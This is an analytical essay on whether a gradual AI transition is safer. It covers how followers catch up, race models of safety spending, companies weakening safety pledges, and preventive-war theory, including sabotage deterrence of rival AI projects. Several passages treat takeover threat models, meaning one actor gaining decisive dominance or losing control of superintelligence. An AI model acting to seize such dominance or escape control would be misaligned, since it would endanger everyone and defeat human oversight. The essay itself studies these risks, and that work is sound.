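Some people doubt that followers would catch up even during a gradual takeoff. In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a takeoff resembling the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster, could still give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead in power to dominate all others. During the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world could probably have conquered it. At ten to a hundred times that speed, a lead of three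 years to about four months might be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length, and Kokotajlo thought a company could keep secrets for a few years more easily than a whole economy could for decades.

Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that this argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival can gain those 300 ideas in under four months, and the leader needs a lead of 3,000 ideas to stay three years ahead.

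A leader that makes all its own discoveries can keep its lead in time. Kokotajlo compared it to a car that joins a motorway three seconds before another and stays three seconds ahead as both accelerate, although the distance between them grows. But if 90% of the leader's progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that widely shared progress makes a decisive strategic advantage less likely, which was close to the opposite of the original claim.

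Kokotajlo still thought one company might pull far enough ahead if it did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A commenter added that spying and leaks depend on people and may not speed up as much as AI research does, which would make secrets easier to keep. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough. Another commenter asked whether domination might depend on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. The correction therefore weakens the case for a single winner, but a gradual transition could still leave dangerous AI with either one actor or many.

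If leads in time shrink when AI progress speeds up, they should grow when all developers slow down. A follower six months behind would be a year behind if everyone worked at half speed. But the transition would also take twice as long, and the world could still spend more time with many actors holding a dangerous capability.

Suppose the leader needs two years to get from a system that can design dangerous viruses to one that can reliably protect people from them. If followers are six months behind, they hold the dangerous capability for 18 months before the protection exists. If everyone moves at half speed, they hold it for three years. If only the leader slows down, and the followers can copy its past work but not overtake it, they hold it for three and a half years. If the leader gets from one system to the other in three months, no follower has the capability before the protection is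 ready.

### What happens to followers when the leader slows down

A common reply is that followers would slow down too, because they depend on the leading developers' work. If all improvements in algorithms came from the leading developers and they stopped making them, only cheaper chips would keep reducing the cost of reproducing a system. Based on the two trends in training costs, a rough estimate is that the fall from $100 million to $1 million would then take about 13 years instead of less than four. Distillation would also become less useful, because followers would have no new models to copy.

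This reply is much stronger for capabilities that do not exist yet. If frontier development stops before any system can design a dangerous virus, followers who rely on copying will not get that capability either. If it stops afterwards, they can still copy it, and people who have downloaded a capable model can find better ways to use it. The reply is also weaker the more followers discover for themselves. As Pilz and colleagues note, leading developers already keep many of their methods secret, so their ideas spread mainly when employees change jobs or when others discover the same thing independently. A slowdown at the frontier wouldn't necessarily prevent such discoveries.

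### Building defences before a capability spreads

The policy researcher Helen Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the period before a capability spreads can also be useful. She distinguished policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. The most advanced systems cost more and more to train, so governments can keep track of the few companies that build them. But a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, becomes cheaper and harder to contain every year. Something that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a powerful laptop only a couple of years later.

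Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and worked partly because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

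Toner instead proposes using the interval as an "adaptation buffer", which begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. During this time, governments could stockpile protective equipment, help electric utilities repair their computer systems, and get sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Researchers can make the buffer start earlier by identifying dangers sooner, and developers can make it end later by keeping new models private for longer. If researchers foresee a capability a year before it appears, and it then takes six months to spread, defenders have 18 months instead of six.

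Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. They argue that restricting which systems people develop and share becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

Because of the performance effect, defenders may also have better AI than attackers. They could use the newest models to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. But Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields may favour the attacker so heavily that a better model isn't enough. For example, a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a poison that somebody designed with a slightly weaker model. The advantage also shrinks if the leading developer stops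 improving its models, although a large company can still run many more copies than an attacker.

Buffers have limits even where defence is possible. Recent estimates put the delay at four to ten months, which is a short time for a hospital or a power company to replace old equipment, so defence depends heavily on people seeing the danger well in advance. Toner is not optimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years. This favours slowing down, provided that the slowdown also delays the spread of dangerous capabilities. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people. If any system above a certain level is uncontrollable, preparing society for more copies of it may achieve little.

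Proliferation is mainly an objection to long transitions. A smooth three-month takeoff gives followers no more time to catch up than a single jump at the end of those three months. But with followers less than a year behind, a transition would have to be extremely fast to finish before they caught up, which would sacrifice most of the learning that gradualists want. The practical choice may be between a transition in which several actors have dangerous AI and a longer one in which many more do. Having close rivals may also change how much the leader spends on safety. In staged transitions, much depends on the length of the pauses. Anthropic's 14-day wait is short compared with a delay of several months, whereas a two-year halt by the leader alone could let followers catch up completely.

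## How close competition changes spending on safety

A company that spends six months testing a model, or sets aside a tenth of its computers for safety research, advances more slowly than it could. It can easily stay ahead despite these precautions if its nearest rival is two years behind, but it may lose first place if the rival is only two months behind. Many critics of gradual transitions fear that leads will shrink during a long transition and that companies will spend less on safety as a result.

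### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this pressure that later researchers have often extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins, where

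score = c − s

The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' safety levels don't affect these probabilities, because those teams never finish building their systems.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs.

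Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.8, the weaker one could win by choosing a level just under 0.5. That would give it nearly a 50% chance of success, worth almost 0.5. Letting the stronger team win would be worth only 0.4 (an 80% chance of an outcome that the weaker team values at 0.5), so the weaker team would compete.

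To prevent this, the stronger team has to cut its own safety to 0.6. The weaker team would then have to go below 0.3 to win, which is worth slightly less to it than the 0.3 it gets by letting the stronger team win. The stronger team wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. In general, when the teams know each other's capabilities,

winner's safety = lead in capability / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 1 instead of 0.5, the chance of disaster would be 70%. If enmity stayed at 0.5 but the lead shrank from 0.3 to 0.1, it would be 80%. The weaker team never wins in any of these cases, but the threat that it might is enough to make the leader take risks.

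The calculation is different if teams don't know even their own capability, perhaps because nobody knows how hard the AI will be to build. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s · e to it. But the cut also costs it x/n, because it makes disaster more likely if the team wins. The gain and the cost balance when

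s = μ / (e · n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Averaged over all the capabilities that teams might have, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
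| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. So does a higher μ, which means that teams differ more in skill, so a team gains little advantage by skipping precautions. More teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams cut safety in this situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

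Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Unlike teams without this information, a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut back on safety.

The model is useful mainly for showing which changes make a race safer or more dangerous. Its percentages are not forecasts, because it treats the race as a single contest with one winner, lets teams trade safety for speed at a fixed rate, and assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous each cut to safety is.

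### How a slower transition changes the race

Time doesn't appear in the model, so a slower transition matters only if it changes the number of teams, their capabilities or their enmity. A long transition is likely to bring in more teams, because followers have time to catch up as costs fall. Adding teams also narrows the lead. With a μ of 1, the average gap between the two best teams falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five. Both the larger number of teams and the narrower lead make the winner less careful.

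But a slow transition may also reduce the advantage of coming first. Suppose that in a fast transition the winner takes everything, so enmity is 1. In a slow one, the company that finishes second might still sell its product, keep its independence and do nearly as well, which would make enmity lower. If teams know each other's capabilities, a fast race between two teams with an enmity of 1 carries a 67% risk. A slow race between five teams carries an 83% risk if enmity stays at 1, the same 67% if it falls to 0.5, and 45% if it falls to 0.25.

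The net effect therefore depends on whether a small lead is enough to dominate. If a company or country a few months ahead could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a slower transition would add competitors without making winning less important. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that government officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. But if the leader would gain only a year of extra profits, a company that understood the danger would have little reason to risk a catastrophe for them. Companies could also deliberately reduce the winner's gains by promising to share extraordinary profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study such a promise, which would make losing the race less costly.

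In a gradual transition, AI that is useful but not yet very dangerous can also earn a great deal of money, which attracts investors and new competitors. In online forums on AI safety, some people argue that a slow takeoff therefore increases the economic pressure to release unsafe systems, even though it makes accidents less likely. One participant tentatively concluded that the safest combination would be a long wait for AGI followed by a fast takeoff. Another answered that a slow takeoff would bring visible accidents, which would lead to better rules and so reduce the pressure to rush. The first participant doubted that this benefit would outweigh the extra time for competition, but wasn't confident and gave no reasons.

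Their disagreement is partly about how much safety costs. If a safe system costs 1% more to build than an unsafe one, most companies would probably pay the difference. If it takes a hundred times as much computing power and three more years of testing, few would build it while they had close rivals. A gradual transition could lower the cost by giving researchers time to find cheaper methods. Companies might then spend less on safety than they would without rivals and still end up with safer systems than after a quick transition.

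Competition can also prevent a transition from being slow. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) argues that AI companies go too fast both because they compete for a prize and because each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for everyone. In Gan's main example, three companies move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, if they race, and 69 months, with a 4% chance, if they all follow a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests. If the companies kept racing but each had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, five times the usual share in the example, the risk would still be 54%.

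Removing only the contest for the prize would close more than 90% of the gap between the 75% and 4% risks. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race as fast as the example assumes, so the example partly assumes the contest's importance. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate of the real danger. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead, removing the contest would close 69% of the gap. Gan also fixes the number of companies at three, so no new competitors can enter during the 69-month transition. The example is better evidence that racing shortens transitions than that long transitions are safe.

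*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that developers who hurry have less time to study each system and become less willing to hold back when capability gets ahead of safety. A transition that everybody expected to be slow could therefore speed up near the end, after many competitors have joined.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company weakening a safety commitment and naming competition as a reason. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards it would need at each level of capability and committed it to pause development if it didn't have them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued in the new policy that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic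 ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also added an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which was still in the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

Competition was not the only reason Anthropic gave. Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over safety. In its own announcement, Anthropic added that more than two years of experience had revealed shortcomings in the policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that explaining the change by competitive pressure was an oversimplification but didn't seem wrong. A company's own account is good evidence that rivals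 influenced its decision, but it can't show that the company would have kept the promise without them. Companies also have a reason to blame competitors, because doing so is more comfortable than admitting that a promise had become expensive to keep.

OpenAI's safety framework, as revised in 2025, lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system first, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026). This resembles how teams respond to each other in the model, although having the option to lower requirements is different from lowering them.

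Other evidence fits the theory but doesn't establish a cause. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+. Competition may explain much of this change, but companies could also have weakened their commitments because the commitments were badly designed or because governments no longer cared about them.

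New models also come out in quick succession. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks' July newsletter, *AISN #77* (2026), covered releases from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta. OpenAI had first limited its model, GPT-5.6, to trusted partners at the US government's request, so rivals were not the only influence on its timing. The leading companies also seem close in capability, since even open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, and other leading companies are presumably closer than that. The theoretical model predicts pressure on safety when releases are frequent and leads are short, but these conditions don't show that any company skipped a test because of a rival.

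Researchers can observe this behaviour more directly in laboratory experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed in a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's previous choice, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This supports the idea that position in a race affects caution, although the participants didn't risk a real disaster or answer to a board, regulators or employees.

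Companies have also held back despite competition. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, partly to improve security, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it was pausing a release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Amodei said Anthropic had earlier kept its Mythos model back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). In September, OpenAI dropped a planned release over safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

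These decisions show that competition does not force companies to release every model as soon as they can, but not how long the companies would have waited without rivals. A delay of a few weeks or months is also easiest for a company whose lead is at least that long.

### Can rivals restrain each other?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams race only once, so none of them can respond later to what another did. In a long transition, companies make many decisions, so one that shows restraint this year can see whether its rivals do the same and change its behaviour next year if they don't.

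Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study when this kind of reciprocity works. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate g, on a scale where full-speed development is 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

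What the firms do depends on how dangerous a race would be:

| Hazard of racing | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both firms race, and permanent restraint is not stable |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both racing and mutual restraint are stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Mutual restraint is stable, but racing is not |

With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would do better if they held back together, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. Restraint can last if each firm would race forever after either one stopped holding back.

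Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard, but real companies may underestimate it. A serious accident that both companies saw might convince them that the hazard is above one of the thresholds, where restraint is in each company's interest. Such warnings are more likely in a continuous transition than in a sudden one, but they have to come early enough. If AI is already far ahead of safety, the leader in the model keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would give up too much growth and leave it exposed to disaster in the meantime.

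Reciprocity also depends on companies seeing what their rivals are doing. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a time, restraint becomes harder to maintain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of hazards, restraint fails if the delay is too long, at least when the hazard can't rise past the upper threshold. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. Repetition explains the difference. In a single race, information about rivals lets the leader see that one is close, while in a repeated race it also lets each side detect cheating and respond.

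A slow transition makes hidden progress less valuable. Six months of secret work gives a company a small lead when AI is improving slowly, but perhaps an overwhelming one during a rapid takeoff. A smooth takeoff that lasted only three months would give companies hardly any time to notice a breach.

Secrecy is still a serious obstacle to restraint. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead, according to Quartz (2026). Restraint also becomes harder to maintain as more companies join, since any one of them may break it. Fudenberg and Koh consider only two firms. Gan finds that if one of three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow only part of the way.

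Competition might sometimes reward safety directly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's responsible practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Amodei is a chief executive defending a strategy, and concedes that it works best for the leading company, whose position also speeds up the whole field. The argument is most plausible for precautions that outsiders can see and that cost little. Recruits and customers can't easily tell, for example, whether a company stopped a secret training run that it should have stopped.

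Even companies that have long shown restraint may race if they expect the next system to let its owner dominate everyone else. The threat that rivals will race in later rounds then loses its force, because the losers could not carry it out. Companies that foresee this have less reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning can undermine restraint in earlier rounds. Mutual restraint is more likely to last if nobody knows which system would give its owner that dominance, or if no single system would.

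## Whether a long period of rival AI powers leads to war

Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States or China, whose governments, unlike the companies, can go to war. Critics of gradual transitions worry that a long multipolar period gives a war more time to start. If the two countries are rival AI powers for twenty years instead of two, there are ten times as many years in which a crisis could escalate into war. But one of the main theories about the causes of war supports the opposite conclusion, because it implies that sudden changes in power are more dangerous than slow ones.

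### Why a declining power might attack

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is normally some peaceful division of the disputed land or influence that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason is that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to mislead. Another is that they may know of a deal they both prefer to war but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

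This lack of trust, which political scientists call a commitment problem, is most serious when power is shifting. If one country is stronger today but its rival is about to overtake it, the rival would happily promise to show restraint later in return for peace now. Once the rival is stronger, though, nobody can hold it to the promise. The declining country knows this and may attack while its chances are still good, even if it doesn't believe its rival will ever invade. As Fearon points out, it fears the peace it will have to accept when it is weak.

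Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be before no bargain can prevent a war. A simple version of the model has two countries that divide something worth 1 in every period, such as a year's worth of trade and influence. Each values the next period a little less than the present one, by a discount factor δ, so the whole future is worth 1/(1 − δ). If the declining country fights now, it has a chance p of winning everything for good, and it pays a one-off cost d. Fighting is therefore worth

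p/(1 − δ) − d

By the next period, its chance of winning will have fallen by Δ. The rising country will then refuse any deal worth less to it than a war, which would cost it r. Its most generous credible offer is to let the declining country have everything for one period and, from then on, whatever is left after the rising country has taken its minimum. The offer is worth

1 + δ · [(p − Δ)/(1 − δ) + r]

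The declining country attacks if fighting is worth more than this, which simplifies to

δΔ/(1 − δ) > 1 − p + d + δr

The left side is the value of the power that the declining country is about to lose. The right side is what peace can offer in return, which is a larger share of the present period than fighting would bring on average, plus the war costs that both countries avoid. This is Powell's general condition applied to one-off costs.

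Suppose δ is 0.9, p is 0.6 and fighting reduces each side's expected value by 0.5. The whole future is worth 10, and fighting is worth 5.5 to the declining country. The right side of the condition is 1.35, so war follows if Δ is more than 0.15, or 15 percentage points. War therefore follows a loss of 30 points in one period but not a single loss of 10 points.

Three losses of 10 points are harder to judge. Each is below the threshold, but a government that sees all three coming will consider them together. The same reasoning, extended over several periods, gives the most that the declining country could get from peace:

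| How the chance of winning falls from 60% to 30% | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points in one period | 5.5 | 4.15 |
| 15 points in each of two periods | 5.5 | 4.74 |
| 10 points in each of three periods | 5.5 | 5.26 |
| 7.5 points in each of four periods | 5.5 | 5.74 |
| 10 points every second period, three times | 5.5 | 5.95 |

Three losses in a row still lead to war, though only narrowly. A quiet period between them makes peace possible. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2015) showed more generally that a fairly slow shift can cause a war if it lasts long enough, and that the war may come only after a delay.

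The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls from 15 points to about 7 if the countries are more patient, with a δ of 0.95. It also falls if the declining country has less bargaining power. In Fearon's version of the model, the rising country dictates the terms, and with the original numbers any loss above 5 points in one period leads to war. The decline from 60% to 30% would then have to take at least six periods to avoid war. But in all these versions, spreading the same shift over more time makes war less likely, so the commitment problem is a reason to prefer a slow transition.

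The risk of war also depends on how destructive it would be. Powell usually assumes that fighting destroys a fixed share c of everything at stake, including future benefits. For very patient countries, war then follows when Δ is greater than c/(1 − c). If a war would destroy 20% of the benefits, only a shift of more than 25 points would cause one. If it would destroy half, no shift is large enough. A rational government would therefore not start an all-out nuclear war to stop a rival's AI project, but it might attempt a limited attack that it expected to do little damage. If it expected the attack to destroy 5% of the benefits, attacking would be worthwhile for a shift of slightly more than 5 points.

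### How AI could shift power

AI progress affects these calculations only by changing the balance of power. Two countries that advance equally fast may see little change in their chances against each other, however quickly the technology moves. If only one country pauses, the balance can shift dangerously because that country falls behind its rival.

Smooth progress in AI can also produce a jump in military power. Powell shows that the danger returns if a small gain, such as control of a mountain pass, suddenly improves one side's chances in a war. An AI system that became slightly better at finding submarines might have the same effect if it could then track a rival's whole fleet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* discusses this worry and similar ones about mobile missile launchers and missile defence. It also reports Fearon's more recent view that countermeasures could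 defeat such a system even if a superintelligence designed it. A government with this worry could still be quick to attack in a crisis, even if the worry was unjustified.

A rising country can sometimes make itself less threatening by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon mentions the old European practice of compensation, in which states that gained territory let their rivals make gains too. The AI equivalent might be to share models or computing power with the rival government. This would reduce the shift in power, but it would also spread dangerous capabilities to that government.

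History offers some support for the theory, though not for its precise thresholds. German leaders in 1914 were willing to risk war partly because they feared Russia's growing strength. But Fearon notes that they seem to have hoped Russia would back down, and thinks the fear probably contributed to the war in combination with other causes. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) points out that shifts in power have only sometimes led to war. Counting cases doesn't settle the matter. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that a proper test needs a measure of how leaders expected the balance of power to change, and that observed changes are a poor substitute.

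The shifts in power that the theory requires may also be rare. Powell concedes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that they must be very large, and that a country that sees itself falling behind can often make up some of the loss by spending more on its army. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that the most dangerous shifts come from deliberate decisions, such as starting a weapons programme, and not from ordinary economic growth. A national project to build superintelligence would be such a decision, while AI that slowly made a whole economy more productive would look more like ordinary growth.

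### What a longer rivalry adds

Even if slow shifts in power are safer, a long rivalry leaves more time for war to start from other causes. Accidents are the clearest example. A false alarm or a misread manoeuvre could start a war between countries that have no reason to want one.

The record of nuclear rivalry gives only a rough estimate of this risk. There has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. If the yearly chance of one had been 4%, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been only about 4%. At 1% a year it would have been 46%, and at 0.1% a year, 93%. The record therefore makes a yearly rate of several per cent unlikely but can't distinguish well between the two lower rates. Over a twenty-year AI rivalry, a 1% yearly rate would mean an 18% chance of war, and a 0.1% rate would mean a 2% chance.

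Advanced AI could raise or lower this rate. *Triple Risk* warns that AI could leave leaders less time to make decisions in a crisis, and that states losing ground might let it control the launch of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. The article also lists ways AI could make war less likely, such as monitoring arms agreements and correcting leaders' misjudgements. A slow transition would also give governments time to develop procedures for handling AI in a crisis, so the rate could fall as the rivalry went on. A twenty-year rivalry would then be less than ten times as dangerous as a two-year one.

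Governments may also disagree about who is ahead. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan's chances were even. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but revealing it would have spoiled Japan's plans, and Russia would have had little reason to believe it. The Russians therefore refused concessions they might have made if they had known their real chances.

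AI makes this sort of mistake easier. Satellites can photograph missiles, but nobody can judge the strength of an AI system by looking at the building that houses it. As *Triple Risk* notes, existing tests of AI are imprecise, and a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Each new model also makes some of what the rivals know about each other out of date. The war of 1904 shows that such disagreements can be deadly, but a few historical cases can't establish how often they would cause wars. If the rivals had time to agree on ways of measuring AI, the disagreements might even shrink.

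A long rivalry could also produce many temporary advantages. In 1937, Hitler told his commanders that Germany's relative strength would peak between 1943 and 1945 and that it had to seize territory by then at the latest. An AI power might see a similar deadline whenever it held a lead it expected to lose. In Powell's model, small temporary advantages do not add up to a war if each stays below the threshold, but leaders may overestimate their advantages. If a rivalry contained ten such episodes, each with a 2% chance that one side would wrongly think it had to attack, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 18%. This risk depends on the number of episodes, so a slow transition increases it only if it contains more of them. There is no good evidence about how often AI leads would change hands.

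The cost of staying armed can itself be a reason for war. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that if the United States had to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely, the expense would lead either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". He wondered whether it was America's duty to start a war at the best possible moment. Powell uses this case to describe a second kind of commitment problem, in which a country that could deter its rival forever attacks to avoid paying for it. If both countries are very patient, at least one prefers war whenever fighting would destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than deterrence would use. For example, if the two countries together spent 10% of their resources on arms every year, a war that destroyed 8% would meet this condition.

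This is the strongest argument in the theory of war against a long AI rivalry, because it depends on how long each side expects the rivalry to last. A government has much less reason to fight over a military burden it expects to end in five years. But the United States and the Soviet Union carried such a burden for decades without going to war. Eisenhower did not attack, so his case is better evidence that governments consider attacking than that they often do it.

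### Sabotage as deterrence

If rivals can't trust each other's promises about AI, they might instead threaten to wreck each other's most dangerous projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the leading AI powers are already roughly in this situation. It calls the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. A country that built a superintelligence before everyone else could dominate its rivals, and if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop any such project, and they could do so by secretly degrading its training runs, launching cyberattacks or, if necessary, bombing its data centres. A government that expects this response has little reason to start the project.

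To keep such a standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments agree in advance how they would escalate, make their data centres more transparent, and build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The arrangement would prevent the sudden shift in power that leads to war in Powell's model. But sabotage is itself a small version of the attack that the model predicts, and its safety depends on whether both governments treat it as small.

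*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is sceptical of the nuclear analogy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two standoffs mathematically. In the nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

[I + (1 − π)D]/π

where I is the cost of the attack, π is the chance that it disarms the enemy, and D is the damage from retaliation. With a D of 100 and no other costs, an attack that works half the time requires a prize above 100, and one that works a tenth of the time requires a prize above 900. The threat of retaliation therefore makes patience attractive. In an AI race, a country that waits doesn't reduce the chance of disaster in this model, because its rival may cause one anyway. Making the disaster worse then gives neither side an additional reason to wait.

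This criticism is a strong objection to the idea that fear of a shared catastrophe will stop a race. It is a weaker objection to relying on sabotage, which works by stopping a country before it can build the AI it is racing for. But sabotage may become harder. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert methods, the only remaining threat would be a physical attack, which would be much more likely to start a war.

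Barnett and Scher (2025) observe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that sabotage also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt them. Today's largest training runs are visible because they use many thousands of advanced chips, but future methods may not need so many. A forum essay, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, goes further, arguing that mutual sabotage would not settle into a stable equilibrium and that the uncertainty would encourage miscalculation.

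Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. That is a good reason to expect threats of sabotage, but not to expect them to work for decades. A sudden crash programme gives rivals an obvious reason to act, but if progress is gradual and each model is only slightly better than the last, rival governments may disagree about which one justifies an attack. A threat without a clear trigger is easier to ignore and easier to misunderstand.

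### Why a quick victory invites attack

A country might try to avoid a long rivalry by getting so far ahead that the contest ends. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for doing this is self-defeating. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence generally assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If China's leaders understand it, they must regard an American project as a threat to their country's survival, which gives them strong reason to stop it before it is finished.

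Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. The rival might fail to grasp the importance of superintelligence, which contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The project might stay secret, which they think is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or the rival might expect to win the race itself, but then victory is uncertain for both sides. They think a government could see a limited attack on data centres or chip factories as less dangerous than waiting, especially if it used cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hoped to avoid nuclear retaliation.

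They also note that a decisive advantage depends on speed. If superintelligence improved military power only gradually, other countries could run their own projects and keep up. This fits the commitment problem, since a slow change gives nobody an urgent reason to strike. A quick bid for dominance could therefore be as dangerous as a much longer rivalry. A 10% annual chance of war over two years adds up to a 19% risk, about the same as a 1% annual chance over twenty years.

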